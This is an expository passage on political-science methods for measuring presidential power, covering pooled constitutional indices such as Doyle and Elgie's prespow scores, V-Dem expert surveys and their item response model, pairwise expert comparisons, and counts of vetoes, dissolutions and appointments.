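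The experts strongly disagreed with weighting all powers equally, yet the new index correlated highly with the old one. This is less surprising than it sounds, because different weights can produce similar totals. Suppose half the powers in a long list count three times as much as the other half, all of them vary equally across countries, and having one power is unrelated to having another. The weighted and unweighted totals would still correlate at about 0.89. If countries with one power tend to have the others too, the correlation will be higher.

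Even when the correlation is high, a legislature whose few powers all carry low weights may fall far down the ranking. Weights are also likely to matter more in a list of ten items than in a list of 32, especially if three of the ten are unrelated to the rest. Anyone who builds an index of presidential power should therefore calculate the total with several plausible sets of weights and report which countries move. The importance ratings by Albert and colleagues could provide one set for the powers they cover. But experts' ratings of general importance may be the wrong weights for a particular purpose, since the powers that shape budgets are not the ones that decide whether a government survives.

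### How far the indices disagree

Some indices of formal power rank the same presidents differently. Doyle and Elgie report a correlation of −0.19 between Shugart and Carey's index of constitutional powers and Lars Johannsen's, so presidents who scored higher on one tended slightly to score lower on the other. Hellman's index and Frye's correlate at 0.50, even though both cover only Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union.

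A correlation of 0.50 is low for this purpose. If both indices were equally noisy measures of the same quantity, half of the variation in each would be noise. A simple regression of turnout on either index, for example, would then underestimate the effect of presidential power by half, on average. If the indices measure different things, the problem is worse, because a finding may hold for one version of presidential power but not another.

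In an earlier conference paper, *The Presidential 'Toolkit'*, Doyle tested this directly by repeating a published study with other indices. The findings were highly sensitive to the choice of index. The 30 significant effects among the 45 studies therefore deserve some caution, particularly where the researchers tried only one index. We can't tell from one repeated study how many of the 30 would change with a different index.

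In *Presidential Power and Party Strength*, Power and Doyle tested whether new democracies with stronger parties have weaker executives, and their results differed between two measures of executive power. With a measure of how far legislatures constrain the executive in practice, the relationship was significant in three of four models. With Doyle and Elgie's score of formal powers, only one of four models reached even the lenient 10 percent level. The difference may not come only from the measures, since the first analysis covered 131 transitions to democracy and the second only 67. *Measuring Presidential and Prime Ministerial Power*, a later survey of such measures, notes that there is no clear consensus on how to measure executive power.

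### Pooling 28 indices

Doyle and Elgie responded to this disagreement by combining existing indices instead of inventing another. They found 35 measures, of which 19 were original and 16 applied an existing measure to other countries or gave different scores. They excluded five that included judgements about practice and two that covered a single country, leaving 28. Their unit of analysis is a period during which a country's constitution gave the president the same powers. Albania, for example, has one period beginning in 1991 and another beginning with its 1998 constitution.

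The indices have different ranges, so Doyle and Elgie first convert every score to a number between 0 and 1:

rescaled score = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Shugart and Carey's score for Panama since 1972 is 17 out of 40, which rescales to 0.43. Three other indices also cover Panama, and the average of the four rescaled scores, 0.47, is the raw version of a score called *prespow1*. A second rescaling then sets the lowest country to 0 and the highest to 1. Readers can check this step with the country scores in the online appendix to *Maximizing the reliability of cross-national measures of presidential power*. The lowest raw average is 0.040, for China, and the highest is 1. Panama's unrounded average is 0.474, so its final score is (0.474 − 0.040) / (1 − 0.040), or 0.45. China's final score is 0 because its raw average is the lowest in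 the set, although that average is above zero.

Averaging gives every index equal influence, including an eccentric one. For their second score, *prespow2*, Doyle and Elgie use principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the 28 indices that captures as much of the variation between countries as possible:

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + … + *a*₂₈*X*₂₈

Each *X* is an index and each *a* is its weight. The more strongly an index correlates with the others, the larger its weight.

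This calculation needs a complete table of scores, but a period has on average only 2.7 of a possible 28, so about nine in ten entries are missing. Doyle and Elgie estimate the missing scores with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. It starts with provisional averages and correlations for the indices, uses them to estimate each missing score from the existing ones, and then recalculates the averages and correlations from the completed table. It repeats these steps until the results hardly change.

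The resulting component accounts for 55 percent of the variation. Shugart and Carey's index, the best known, has a weight of 0.09, while one by Elgie and Moestrup has 0.25 and two others have almost none. Doyle and Elgie also repeated the analysis with a different way of filling gaps in the data and a method that allows for change over time. These scores correlated with *prespow2* at over 0.93, which suggests that the result does not depend much on the technique, though both techniques start from the same sparse data.

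The choice between the simple average and the weighted version still matters for individual countries:

| Country and period | *prespow1* | *prespow2* |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, from 1938 | 0.062 | 0.293 |
| Austria, from 1945 | 0.092 | 0.346 |
| France, 1963–2008 | 0.131 | 0.465 |
| United States, from 1788 | 0.289 | 0.344 |
| Iceland, from 1944 | 0.325 | 0.846 |
| Panama, from 1972 | 0.452 | 0.636 |
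| Russia, from 1994 | 0.561 | 0.784 |
| Cyprus, from 1960 | 0.648 | 0.697 |

The rankings in the two columns can be compared, but the levels cannot, because each column has its own lowest and highest country. Russia's president ranks well above Iceland's in the first column but below in the second. France and the United States also switch order. Doyle and Elgie make no firm recommendation, but they suggest, based on the standard errors, that *prespow1* may suit studies of Latin America and *prespow2* may suit studies of Africa or of all regions together.

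### Cyprus and the meaning of the intervals

Only two indices cover Cyprus. Hicken and Stoll gave its president 13 out of 40, or 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 1996 index by Shugart gave 16 out of 16, or 1. The average is 0.66, which is far from both scores. Doyle and Elgie think a high score may be plausible because Cyprus has the only presidential system in Europe. This argument is weak because the type of system is a poor guide to formal powers. Rereading the Cypriot constitution would do more to resolve the disagreement than averaging the two scores.

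Doyle and Elgie publish a 95 percent confidence interval with each score based on more than one index, to show how far the indices agree. For Cyprus, the interval runs from −3.6 to 5.0. Scores can only fall between 0 and 1, so this cannot be a range of possible values for the president's power. The interval is so wide because Cyprus has only two observations, and the formula therefore multiplies the standard error of 0.34 by 12.7 to get the distance from the score to each end. Doyle and Elgie leave it to each researcher whether to keep Cyprus in a study.

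For 54 of the 181 periods, only one index has a score, so there is no interval to show disagreement, though a reader may need one most in these cases. The Comoros from 2002 has the maximum score of 1 on *prespow1* because the only index covering it gave the president the top score. A careless reader could take the missing interval as a sign of certainty. A narrow interval can also mislead, since two indices may agree only because the second copied its reading of an article from the first.

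### Reliability or validity

Doyle and Elgie accept Fortin's argument that any index of presidential power is likely to have a problem of validity. But they say most concepts in social science have the same problem, including voter turnout, social equality and corruption, so they concentrate on making the scores more reliable. Turnout is a poor comparison because researchers can count votes, even if they disagree about whom to include among the eligible voters. Corruption is a closer one. The reply is a reasonable defence of using imperfect scores, but it does not answer Fortin's objection that equal totals can stand for very different powers.

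Pooling indices can improve reliability considerably, because coding slips and odd readings of a constitutional article can partly cancel out. If four indices measured the same quantity with equally large, unrelated errors, and each pair correlated at 0.5, their average would have a reliability of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.8, where 1 means no noise.

Averaging the indices does not cancel the errors they share, and they probably share many. Sixteen of the original 35 measures reuse another measure's scheme. Nearly all the indices add up their items, so averaging them still assumes that one power can replace another. Principal component analysis may even make the problem worse, because it gives more weight to indices that resemble the others, whether they agree because they are right or because they share a mistake.

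Pooling might still improve validity a little, because every list omits something and an average over several lists covers a wider range of powers than any one of them. That benefit is hard to verify, and Doyle and Elgie do not claim it. The title of Doyle's conference paper referred to maximising the validity of the measures, but the title of the published article refers to reliability instead.

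One test of validity is whether the scores move in the right direction when a constitution changes, and in Argentina they do. The 1994 reform wrote emergency decrees, legislative delegation and partial vetoes into the constitution, and the president's *prespow1* score rose from 0.288 to 0.407. Doyle and Elgie's appendix presents this as confirmation. The same reform also created a cabinet chief whom Congress could remove, so its overall effect on the president's formal power depends partly on how the separate powers are weighted.

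The score tracks constitutional change less well in Finland. The country restricted the president's right to dissolve parliament in 1991, yet *prespow2* rises from 0.462 for 1957–1994 to 0.553 for 1995–1999. Judging by the published intervals, two indices cover the earlier period and five cover the later one, so the rise probably comes from the change of sources. The score then falls to 0.269 under the constitution of 2000, as it should. Comparisons over time are therefore safest when the same indices cover both periods.

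Doyle and Elgie advise researchers with a theory about one power, such as the veto or decrees, to measure that power directly. A combined score also cannot serve as the measure of formal power in a comparison with actual power, because it does not give separate figures for vetoes, decrees and appointments.

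## Measuring power in practice by expert judgement

A head of state's actual power includes the power to do things they have never tried, so reading the constitution and counting vetoes cannot fully reveal it. Researchers therefore ask people who know a country well to judge what its president or monarch could do.

### Siaroff's nine items

The simplest version of this approach relies on one author's judgement. In 2003 the political scientist Alan Siaroff scored presidents on nine yes-or-no items, using the constitution and political practice together to decide each answer. Two items concern elections: whether the people elect the president, and whether presidential and legislative elections take place at the same time. The other seven concern powers:

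- appointing key officials at the president's own discretion
- chairing the cabinet
- vetoing bills
- using long-lasting emergency or decree powers
- playing a central part in foreign policy
- playing a central part in forming the government
- dissolving the legislature at will

Austria's president scores a total of 1 on the nine items, Ireland's 3 and France's 7. Each total includes one point for popular election, which may well strengthen a president but is not itself a power. None of the three gets a point for simultaneous elections, the other item that is not about powers, so they score 0, 2 and 6 on the remaining seven.

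These scores reflect everyday politics better than the formal ones do. Shugart and Carey's totals for non-legislative powers put Austria's president one point above France's, whereas Siaroff puts Austria at the bottom of the scale and France near the top. Austria's score of 0 is somewhat too low, since Thomas Klestil kept two men out of the cabinet in 2000. A yes-or-no item cannot record a power that is small, or one that grows when parliament has no majority.

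Yes-or-no items also measure gradual change poorly, because a slow loss of power doesn't affect the score until an answer changes from yes to no. Finland's total drops from 5 before the constitution of 2000 to 2 after it. Anckar describes a slower dismantling of the president's powers, which began when Kekkonen left office and was still going on four decades later.

Combining text and practice in one answer causes a more basic problem. Doyle and Elgie's simple average of formal indices puts Ireland's president slightly below Austria's, while Siaroff puts Ireland's above. The difference may come from practice or from a different reading of the two constitutions, and Siaroff's scores do not show which. Subtracting his score from a formal one also does not measure the gap between formal and actual power, because the constitution has influenced both scores.

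### What V-Dem asks

V-Dem asks about practice separately. For most powers, its experts judge whether the head of state would be likely to succeed if he or she tried to use them. Under V-Dem's 2025 codebook, they should judge what the head of state could really do, "regardless of whether this is regulated by law" and of whether anyone has ever used the power.

| Power | Lowest answer | Answers in between | Highest answer |
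|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing ministers | No | Head of the cabinet only, with the legislature's consent; all ministers, with its consent; head of the cabinet only, without its consent | All ministers, without the legislature's consent |
| Dismissing ministers | No | Only in response to specific events; at own discretion, with restrictions | At own discretion, without restrictions |
| Dissolving the legislature | No | Only in response to specific events; at own discretion, with restrictions | At own discretion, without restrictions |
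| Vetoing laws | No | Simple majority can override; absolute majority can override; larger majority can override | No override possible |
| Proposing laws | No | Yes, but other bodies can too | Yes, with some areas reserved for the head of state |

In the codebook, the scale for proposing laws is reversed, with 0 for the most power and 2 for none. Anyone who adds up the answers without flipping this item will give heads of state a higher total for lacking the power.

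The wording of some questions limits what the answers can show. V-Dem tells experts to ignore political repercussions, such as a vote of no confidence, when they judge whether a head of state could dismiss ministers. In Austria, parliament's ability to vote out the next government is a main reason the president's power of dismissal is weak in practice. An expert who follows V-Dem's instruction has to disregard this and may well give the president a high score.

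The question about appointing ministers counts a head of state as having the power if their approval is necessary. The answers depend on whether the legislature must consent and whether the power covers the whole cabinet. They do not distinguish a president who picks the ministers from one who signs the chancellor's list and has refused only once.

Another question is who must approve a head of state's important decisions on domestic policy. The options include the military, the ruling party and a foreign power. Experts choose "none" for a ruler who needs nobody's approval, but under the codebook, they must also choose it for a head of state who has no power to make such decisions. An absolute monarch and a figurehead can therefore get the same answer, and researchers need other information to tell them apart.

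V-Dem's questions on the head of state leave out foreign policy, decrees and pardons. Kekkonen's dominance rested largely on foreign policy, so these questions would measure it only where it affected ministers, parliament or domestic decisions.

### From several opinions to one estimate

V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question for each country and year. *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 experts per country and survey. Normally at least three of the five are citizens or permanent residents of the country. The experts work independently and state how confident they are in each rating. For the years before 1900, each country usually has only one or two experts.

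Averaging the ratings would be misleading if the experts use the scale differently. One expert may say a president can dissolve parliament "with restrictions", while another says the same president can do so only "in response to specific events". V-Dem therefore uses an item response model, a technique from educational testing that can estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions at the same time.

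The model assumes that a president's true power to dissolve parliament, for example, is a point *z* on a continuous scale. Each expert perceives this point with some error, then chooses an answer by comparing it with personal cut-off points, called thresholds. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that an expert chooses answer *k* is

P(*k*) = Φ((*τ*ₖ − *z*) / *σ*) − Φ((*τ*ₖ₋₁ − *z*) / *σ*)

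*τ*ₖ is the expert's threshold between answer *k* and the next one up, and *σ* is the typical size of the expert's errors. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance into a probability. Each expert has their own thresholds and *σ*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *z* is 0.5 and that two experts both have a *σ* of 0.5. The lenient one answers 2 or higher whenever the perceived power is above 0, while the strict one does so only when it is above 1. The lenient expert will answer 2 or higher 84 percent of the time and the strict one 16 percent, although both perceive the same president's power equally well. A third expert who is as lenient as the first but has a *σ* of 2 will answer 2 or higher 60 percent of the time, not much better than tossing a coin, so the model gives this expert's rating little weight.

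The model has to estimate the presidents' powers, the experts' thresholds and the errors together. With ratings from a single country, it could not distinguish a weak president from a strict panel of experts. V-Dem therefore recruits "bridge coders", now 600 to 700, who rate more than one country over long periods. It also invites experts to rate vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases. Because everyone reads the same description, differences between the ratings help to show how the experts' thresholds differ.

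These links between countries are still sparse. Coppedge and colleagues found that even extensive bridge coding did not make ratings fully comparable across countries. They therefore treat a run of years in which no expert changes a rating as one observation, which gives the bridge coders more weight. They also assume that experts' thresholds do not differ too widely. For each country and year, the model starts with the average of the raw ratings, weighted by the experts' confidence, and then adjusts it to fit the data.

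The result is a range of plausible values, each with a probability. V-Dem publishes the median as its main estimate. On its scale, 0 is roughly the average across all countries and years, so a score of 0 does not mean that a head of state has no power. V-Dem fits the model to each question separately, so a 1 for the veto does not represent the same amount of power as a 1 for dissolution.

V-Dem also converts the estimates back to the scale of the original answers. If the model gives answer 4 a probability of 90 percent and answer 3 a probability of 10 percent, the converted score is 3.9. These scores are easier to compare with a constitutional scale, but Coppedge and colleagues warn that the conversion distorts the distances between them.

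The published interval around each score contains 68 percent of the probability, so it is about half as wide as the familiar 95 percent interval. Two presidents' intervals can overlap even when one president is probably more powerful. If their scores differ by 1 and each has an independent standard error of 0.6, the intervals overlap, but the probability that the higher-scoring president has more power is about 88 percent. Researchers can calculate such probabilities from the full distributions, which V-Dem also publishes.

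The model can correct for strict or lenient experts, but not for a mistake that all of them share. If five experts learned about the presidency from the same textbook, they may agree on a wrong answer, and the interval around it will be narrow. The model also gives less weight to an expert who consistently differs from the others, even if that expert is the only one who knows how often the president has privately turned down a minister.

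### Relative power and Anckar's score

V-Dem also has a variable for the "relative power" of the head of state and the head of government, which it uses to decide which of them is the chief executive. The variable covers only the appointment and dismissal of ministers, so a president who directs foreign policy while the prime minister chooses the cabinet would look like the weaker of the two. Researchers who compare the two offices should also check the estimates for heads of government, because the 2025 codebook reports convergence problems for several questions about that office, including the one on appointing ministers. This means that repeated runs of the model had not fully settled on the same thresholds.

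Anckar uses a wider set of V-Dem questions to study all democratic dual executives from 1850 to 2019. Anckar identifies nine relevant powers in the dataset but drops some because they overlap, leaving seven questions that produce the score from 0 to 7 described earlier. This comparison would have been almost impossible before V-Dem, because nobody had collected information on practice for so many countries and years.

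Because the score is a simple sum, a head of state who fully controlled the cabinet and had no other power would score 3, while one whose only power was to dissolve parliament at will would score 1. The question on domestic policy needs particular care because the answer "none" is ambiguous.

Adding up the seven values also discards V-Dem's information about uncertainty unless the researcher carries it through to the total. V-Dem does this for its own indices by calculating each index hundreds of times, each time with a different set of plausible values for the items. The same method would work for Anckar's score, but it would probably understate the total's uncertainty. If each of the seven items has a standard error of 0.1, the total has a standard error of 0.26 when the errors are unrelated and 0.7 when they are perfectly correlated. The true figure is probably in between, because largely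 the same experts answer all the questions about a country, and someone who overrates the president's veto may overrate the other powers too.

### Comparing powers in pairs

Experts may find it easier to say which of two powers is greater than to place each on a scale. In *Where Is Presidential Power?*, Lowande and Shipan (2021) used such comparisons to measure the American president's discretion, or freedom to change policy without Congress. They invited 173 scholars to compare 54 policy areas, and 128 completed the survey. Each saw 20 random pairs, such as national parks and media regulation, and chose the area in which presidents have more discretion. Each area appeared in about 95 comparisons on average.

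Lowande and Shipan then estimated a discretion score *d* for each area. In their model, the probability that an expert chooses area *j* over area *i* is

P(*j* over *i*) = exp(*q*(*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ)) / (1 + exp(*q*(*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ)))

The quality score *q* depends on how much the expert agrees with the others. If one area scores 1 point higher than another, an expert with a *q* of 1 chooses it 73 percent of the time, while an expert with a *q* of 0.2 chooses it only 55 percent of the time. As in V-Dem's model, well-informed dissenters risk losing influence.

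The experts judged presidents to have the most discretion over war, military intelligence and trade, and the least over monetary policy. Gun control and abortion were also in the bottom quarter. The experts generally saw more discretion in foreign policy than in domestic policy, as political scientists have argued since the 1960s. They might have answered this way only because they knew the theory, so Lowande and Shipan repeated the analysis without the political scientists and got very similar results.

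Lowande and Shipan also compared the scores with what presidents had done. Policy areas with more discretion tended to have more executive orders after 1992, but the correlation was weak, at 0.29 (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.52). It rose to 0.52 with a broader count of presidential actions. They explain that the increase comes partly from counting tariff changes and leaving out some policy areas that did not match. The evidence supports the scores to some extent, but a close match was unlikely because presidents do not use all the discretion they have.

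This method can rank powers but cannot show how large any of them is, because adding 10 to every discretion score would leave all the probabilities in the model unchanged. The results show that presidents have less discretion over gun control than over war, but not whether they have much or little over either. Lowande and Shipan based their definition of discretion on the president's legal authority, so their scores do not separate formal power from actual power.

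For a dual executive, a researcher could ask experts to compare powers such as rejecting a minister and dissolving parliament. The researcher would also need fixed reference points, such as a power that everyone agrees the president lacks, before comparing the results with a score based on the constitution.

### Experts may repeat the constitution

V-Dem's answer options make it easy for experts to rely on the constitution. An expert who thinks a president could successfully veto a bill must then say what majority could override the veto, and the obvious place to look is the constitution. The codebook's examples of restrictions on dissolution, such as limits on how often a president may use the power, closely resemble those in Shugart and Carey's scale. Practice therefore affects these scores mainly through the choice between "no" and some form of "yes". The scores should be better at detecting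 a power that has disappeared in practice than one that has become weaker.

Siaroff's 0 for Austria shows that an expert's score can differ greatly from the powers a constitution grants, but one scholar's score does not show how often this happens among V-Dem's experts. Lowande and Shipan's check, which excluded political scientists, does not settle this either, because most of the remaining experts were legal scholars, who may be especially likely to think about power in terms of legal authority.

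V-Dem's general validity tests also provide little evidence about this problem. Its index of electoral democracy correlates at 0.90 with Freedom House's ratings of political rights and at 0.85 with Polity, another measure of democracy, but experts can agree on how democratic a country is without knowing whether its president could veto a bill.

A better test would use powers that convention has blocked without a change to the constitution's text. If experts still rate such a power highly, they are probably repeating the text. Researchers can look for this in the individual ratings, which V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) offers for 273 indicators, along with estimates of each expert's reliability. A change in the constitution is less useful because it usually changes actual power too. When Finland restricted the president's right to dissolve parliament in 1991, for example, experts who had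 only read the amendment would still have been correct to lower their ratings for practice.

In a new survey, researchers could ask the same experts to rate the text and the practice side by side. This would at least make the experts notice the difference, but some might exaggerate it because they think the researchers expect one.

### The person and the office

V-Dem gives its experts the name of each head of state who served for at least 100 days and tells them to pay close attention to these names. Its scores therefore describe a particular person in office at a particular time. This suits a measure of actual power, but it makes the scores less useful for judging what the office would allow someone else to do.

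Comparing successive holders of the office helps to separate the two, and V-Dem covers many of them. Teorell and Lindberg (2019), in *Beyond Democracy-Dictatorship Measures*, used its data to study how 3,937 heads of state gained and could lose office, whether through heredity, the military, a ruling party, direct election or the confidence of others. These measures concern what a head of state's position depends on, not how much power it brings, but they can help to explain why two people with the same formal powers differ in what they dare to do.

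V-Dem's yearly scores can be misleading when the president changes mid-year, because they average the ratings, weighting each by the number of days it applied. If a president who scores 1 leaves after 90 days and a successor who scores 3 serves the remaining 275, the year's score is about 2.5, which describes neither president. The version of the dataset with exact dates avoids this.

V-Dem's experts must rate whoever effectively acts as head of state, even if someone else formally holds the office. In some socialist countries, this was the chairman of the communist party. The same rule applies when a head of state is too old or ill to perform the role and another person takes over. This makes sense for finding out who had power, but it can ruin a comparison with the constitution, because the formal score would describe the official president while the score for practice would describe the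 party chairman. Researchers should therefore check the names in the dataset before they calculate the gap between the two scores.

Lowande and Shipan asked their experts about the period covering Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, two Democrats and two Republicans, to try to keep them from judging a single president. The scores match executive orders from after 1992 better than earlier ones, which suggests that the experts did think about this period. But the experts answered in the spring of 2019, when Trump was in office, and recent disputes over tariffs and immigration may have influenced them. The survey cannot show how much these disputes affected the answers, because it produced one score for the whole period.

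### Powers that nobody has tried

When a head of state has never tried to use a power, experts have to predict what would happen if they did. They can draw on the constitution, similar countries and how politicians react when someone suggests using the power. This is weaker evidence than an actual attempt, but it is better than counting past uses, which would automatically score the power as zero.

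V-Dem's intervals reflect how many experts answered, how far they disagreed and their estimated reliability, so they do not reliably show when experts are guessing. If all five experts infer from the constitution that a president could dissolve parliament, the interval may be narrow although none of them has seen a president try. If the president then tried and failed, the experts might disagree about why, and the interval could widen even though there was now more evidence.

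Experts' confidence ratings help somewhat, because experts can agree on a score and still report that they are unsure. But confidence also depends on temperament, and an expert may feel certain about a constitutional article without having considered whether ministers or the army would obey the head of state. Researchers would learn more by asking whether each rating is based on a successful use of the power, a failed attempt to use it, a credible threat to use it, or only the text and general knowledge. They could then publish the answers beside the scores and check whether their conclusions still hold without the untested powers.

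## Measuring power in practice from what presidents do

Experts who rate powers that have never been used may simply repeat what the constitution says. Researchers can instead count vetoes, dismissals and dissolutions, which are dated and documented, without relying on anyone's opinion. *Presidential Activism in Central and Eastern Europe* (Köker 2016) defines presidential activism as a president's discretionary use of formal powers. Activism is easier to observe than power, but a low count does not necessarily mean a weak president, because a president who gets everything he wants from a friendly government has no reason to veto its bills.

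### Acts that leave a record

Researchers can count at least five kinds of act, though each count leaves something out.

| Act | What to record | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | Vetoes as a share of bills passed, and how many parliament overrode | Bills that parliament changed or dropped to avoid a veto |
| Decrees | Decrees that make new law, and how long they lasted | Laws that a friendly majority passed at the president's request |
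| Refused appointments | The rejected name, and who got the post instead | Names that nobody proposed because they expected a refusal |
| Dissolutions and dismissals | Who began the process, and whether the president could have refused | Threats, and resignations after a private hint |
| Ministers without a party | Their share of cabinet posts | Ministers from the president's own party whom the president chose |

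Vetoes should be counted relative to the number of bills parliament passes, because Köker found that presidents veto more often when parliament passes more bills. Ten vetoes are therefore weaker evidence of a president's power in a year with 400 bills than in a year with 50. The outcome of each veto also matters, because a veto that parliament overrides may only delay the bill.

Presidents sometimes act in ways that no article of the constitution provides for. Schleiter (2004), in *Governments in European Semi-Presidential Regimes*, recorded how governments ended in 15 countries up to the end of 2003. The codebook has separate codes for a president who dissolved parliament, dismissed the cabinet or requested its resignation. The last code suits cases like the two Finnish governments that resigned in the early 1970s, apparently at President Kekkonen's prompting. But Schleiter relied on published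 reference works and news archives, so a request that stayed private can't be distinguished from no involvement. The dataset also includes scores for each president's formal powers, so researchers can compare those powers with what the president did under the same government.

Definitions can change these counts considerably. Schleiter codes cohabitation whenever the president has no link to any party in government, so a president who belongs to no party counts as cohabiting even if the cabinet is full of sympathisers.

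### Ministers without a party

Parties in parliamentary systems normally give cabinet posts to their own members, so a minister who belongs to no party may be a sign of the president's influence. Amorim Neto and Strøm (2006), in *Breaking the Parliamentary Chain of Delegation*, built this idea into a model in which the prime minister proposes ministers and the president can veto them. If the two come from different parties, a minister without a party may be someone both accept. In that case, the president has influenced the prime minister's choice, even without rejecting anyone.

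The model predicts more ministers without a party where the president has greater powers, and fewer where the prime minister's electoral prospects are good. Amorim Neto and Strøm tested it on 134 European cabinets from the 1990s, in twelve semi-presidential and twelve parliamentary systems, and found significant support for both predictions. The president's powers therefore predicted what researchers took to be a sign of presidential behaviour.

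It is doubtful that appointments of ministers without a party are a good sign of presidential power. Köker closely studied how governments formed in Central and Eastern Europe and found that these ministers often got their posts without any help from the president. He also found that presidents were very active in placing members of their own parties in the cabinet. Counting ministers without a party can therefore overstate or understate a president's power. Some scholars read the appointment of such ministers as a sign that the prime minister, not the president, has gained freedom from the parties.

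Errors like these would usually weaken a correlation rather than create one, so they don't by themselves explain away Amorim Neto and Strøm's result. A more serious possibility is that countries with powerful presidents also had weak parties in the 1990s, when many of them were new democracies, and would have had more ministers without a party anyway. The share of such ministers is weak evidence of a single president's power. Martinez Gallardo and Schleiter (2014) report that about one minister in four in Latin America has no party. Presidents there pick the cabinet, so the share indicates how they used that power.

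### Does direct election make presidents more active?

In *Presidents with Prime Ministers*, Tavits (2009) used statistics and case studies from democracies across the world and found that directly elected presidents were no more active than others. Many scholars had assumed that directly elected presidents would feel entitled to use their powers to the full, while those elected by parliament would hold back. Tavits found that activism depended on political opportunity, meaning the strength and party make-up of parliament and government. Presidents intervened more when parliament was fragmented, when the government had no stable majority, and when the government and the majority opposed them ideologically.

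Tavits thinks that formal powers set the limits of what a president can do, while politics largely explains how much the president does within those limits.

Köker adopted much of this framework and collected data on vetoes, requests for a court to review a law, and bills that presidents introduced in nine countries between 1990 and 2010. The countries were all the Central and Eastern European states that joined the European Union in 2004 and 2007, except Slovenia, whose president has no legislative powers. He came to the opposite conclusion about elections, finding that directly elected presidents vetoed significantly more often. Vetoes were also more common under cohabitation, and when either the government or the president's party held few seats. Fragmentation of parliament, which mattered in Tavits's account, had no significant effect.

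None of Köker's five main hypotheses concerned how strong a president's formal powers were. Those powers determined which acts were possible, and the statistics on introducing bills and asking for a review were much less informative because so few presidents could do these things. But his case studies do show one way the wording of a power affects its use. The size of the president's party in parliament mattered only when that party was in government or when overriding a veto took a large majority, since a modest number of loyal members can then block the override. His later book, *Presidential activism and veto power in central and eastern Europe*, also reports strong support for the effect of direct election.

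Köker's evidence is more direct but narrower. He counted the acts himself, where earlier researchers mostly had to rely on proxies, but he covered only nine countries. Most of them never changed how they chose their president, so some other national difference could account for part of the effect. A country that changes its method gives a better comparison. The Czech Republic first elected its president by popular vote in 2013, and the winner, Miloš Zeman, used his legislative powers less than his two predecessors, according to Kopeček (2023). This was apparently because he seldom succeeded with them, so his low count seems to reflect weakness rather than restraint, although one president cannot overturn Köker's finding.

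France is a problem for both accounts. Abedi (2009), in a review of Tavits's book, objects that French presidents are less active under cohabitation and strongest when their own side governs. Bucur, in *Cabinet ministers under competing pressures*, found the same pattern in how long French ministers kept their posts, with the president having more influence over the cabinet's composition under unified government. A French president whose allies govern can remove a minister through the prime minister, whereas presidents elsewhere often use the veto because they no longer have any influence over the cabinet. A single activism score that included both vetoes and control over ministers would therefore combine two things that can move in opposite directions.

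Formal powers may also affect the consequences of cohabitation. *Prime ministerial autonomy and intra-executive conflict under semi-presidentialism* uses data on 187 European cabinets between 1990 and 2015. It argues that cohabitation's effect on conflict depends on whether the president can threaten the government, since a prime minister can ignore a hostile president who cannot do harm.

### The veto that never happens

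Suppose the current policy is 0 on some scale, parliament wants 10 and the president wants 4. The president has an absolute veto, which parliament cannot override. If the president vetoes a bill, policy stays at 0, which is 4 away from what the president wants. The president will therefore accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 away. Parliament anticipates this and passes 8. Without the veto power it would have passed 10, so the power moved policy by 2 even though the president never used it.

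Now suppose the president wants 6. He will accept anything up to 12, so parliament passes 10 and the veto makes no difference. The record shows zero vetoes in both cases.

A weaker veto can even produce a higher count of vetoes. Suppose the president again wants 4, but two-thirds of parliament can override a veto, and the member whose vote would complete the two-thirds wants 4.5. That member will accept anything up to 9, so parliament passes 9. The president prefers the old policy and may veto the bill. If he does, parliament overrides him, and the count is one veto instead of none, even though the veto power has moved policy by only 1 instead of 2.

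Nobody in this example spends time on a bill that is certain to fail, so a successful veto needs another explanation. Parliament may have misjudged the president. If it had wrongly believed that he wanted 5, it would have passed 10, he would have vetoed the bill and policy would have stayed at 0. A president may also want a public quarrel. Köker's interviews with presidential aides suggest that directly elected presidents had to be active to secure their re-election. A veto for that purpose may reflect the next election more than the president's power over legislation.

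To find the 2 points, a researcher has to know what parliament would have passed otherwise, and counting vetoes doesn't show that. An early draft at 10 would help, but a minister who knows the president well may never write one. A researcher could also compare the laws that the same majority passes under two successive presidents with different views. If the bills change when the president does, and nothing else important changes, the presidency probably has influence even if neither president vetoes anything.

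### Dissolution and election results

Studying outcomes can sometimes reveal what a list of acts leaves out. *Presidents, Assembly Dissolution and the Electoral Performance of Prime Ministers* tests whether presidents who can affect the date of an election use this power to help their allies. It covers 190 parliamentary elections in 18 European democracies from 1945, or from the start of democracy, to June 2013. Charles de Gaulle called an early French election during the unrest of 1968, and the governing parties gained votes. When Jacques Chirac called one in 1997, his allies lost office, so the power to choose the date does not guarantee success.

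The study measures formal power with Goplerud and Schleiter's index and classes presidents as strong if they score at least 5 out of 10. It counts a prime minister as allied if the president's party is in the government. Under strong presidents, the parties of allied prime ministers won an average of 36.7 percent of the vote, compared with 27.8 percent for those of other prime ministers. Under weak presidents, the parties of allied prime ministers did slightly worse than the others.

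Party popularity, rather than dissolution, might explain much of the nine-point difference, because popular parties tend to win both presidencies and parliamentary elections. The study therefore controls for the party's previous result, economic growth, direct presidential elections and the time between the two elections. With these controls, the advantage of an alliance with a strong president falls to about five percentage points in both votes and seats, and remains statistically significant. The advantage with a weak president is about two points in votes and is not significant.

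The argument depends mainly on the comparison between strong and weak presidents. If popularity helps allied parties equally in both groups, any extra advantage under strong presidents must come from something else. The study's defense of this assumption is that constitutions mostly date from crises, when parties could not foresee which rules would benefit them, and that later changes needed broad support.

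But the comparison is imprecise. The estimate for weak presidents, 2.2 points, has a standard error of 3.5 because it comes from only 52 elections. The difference between the two estimates is 2.9 points, with a standard error of roughly 3.7 if their errors are unrelated, so these figures alone cannot show that the two effects differ. A second analysis, which uses the whole scale instead of two groups, gives better evidence of a difference. Raising a president's dissolution power from 0 to 10 lifts an allied prime minister's predicted vote from 28 to 35 percent, while the predicted vote of other prime ministers stays at about 28 percent.

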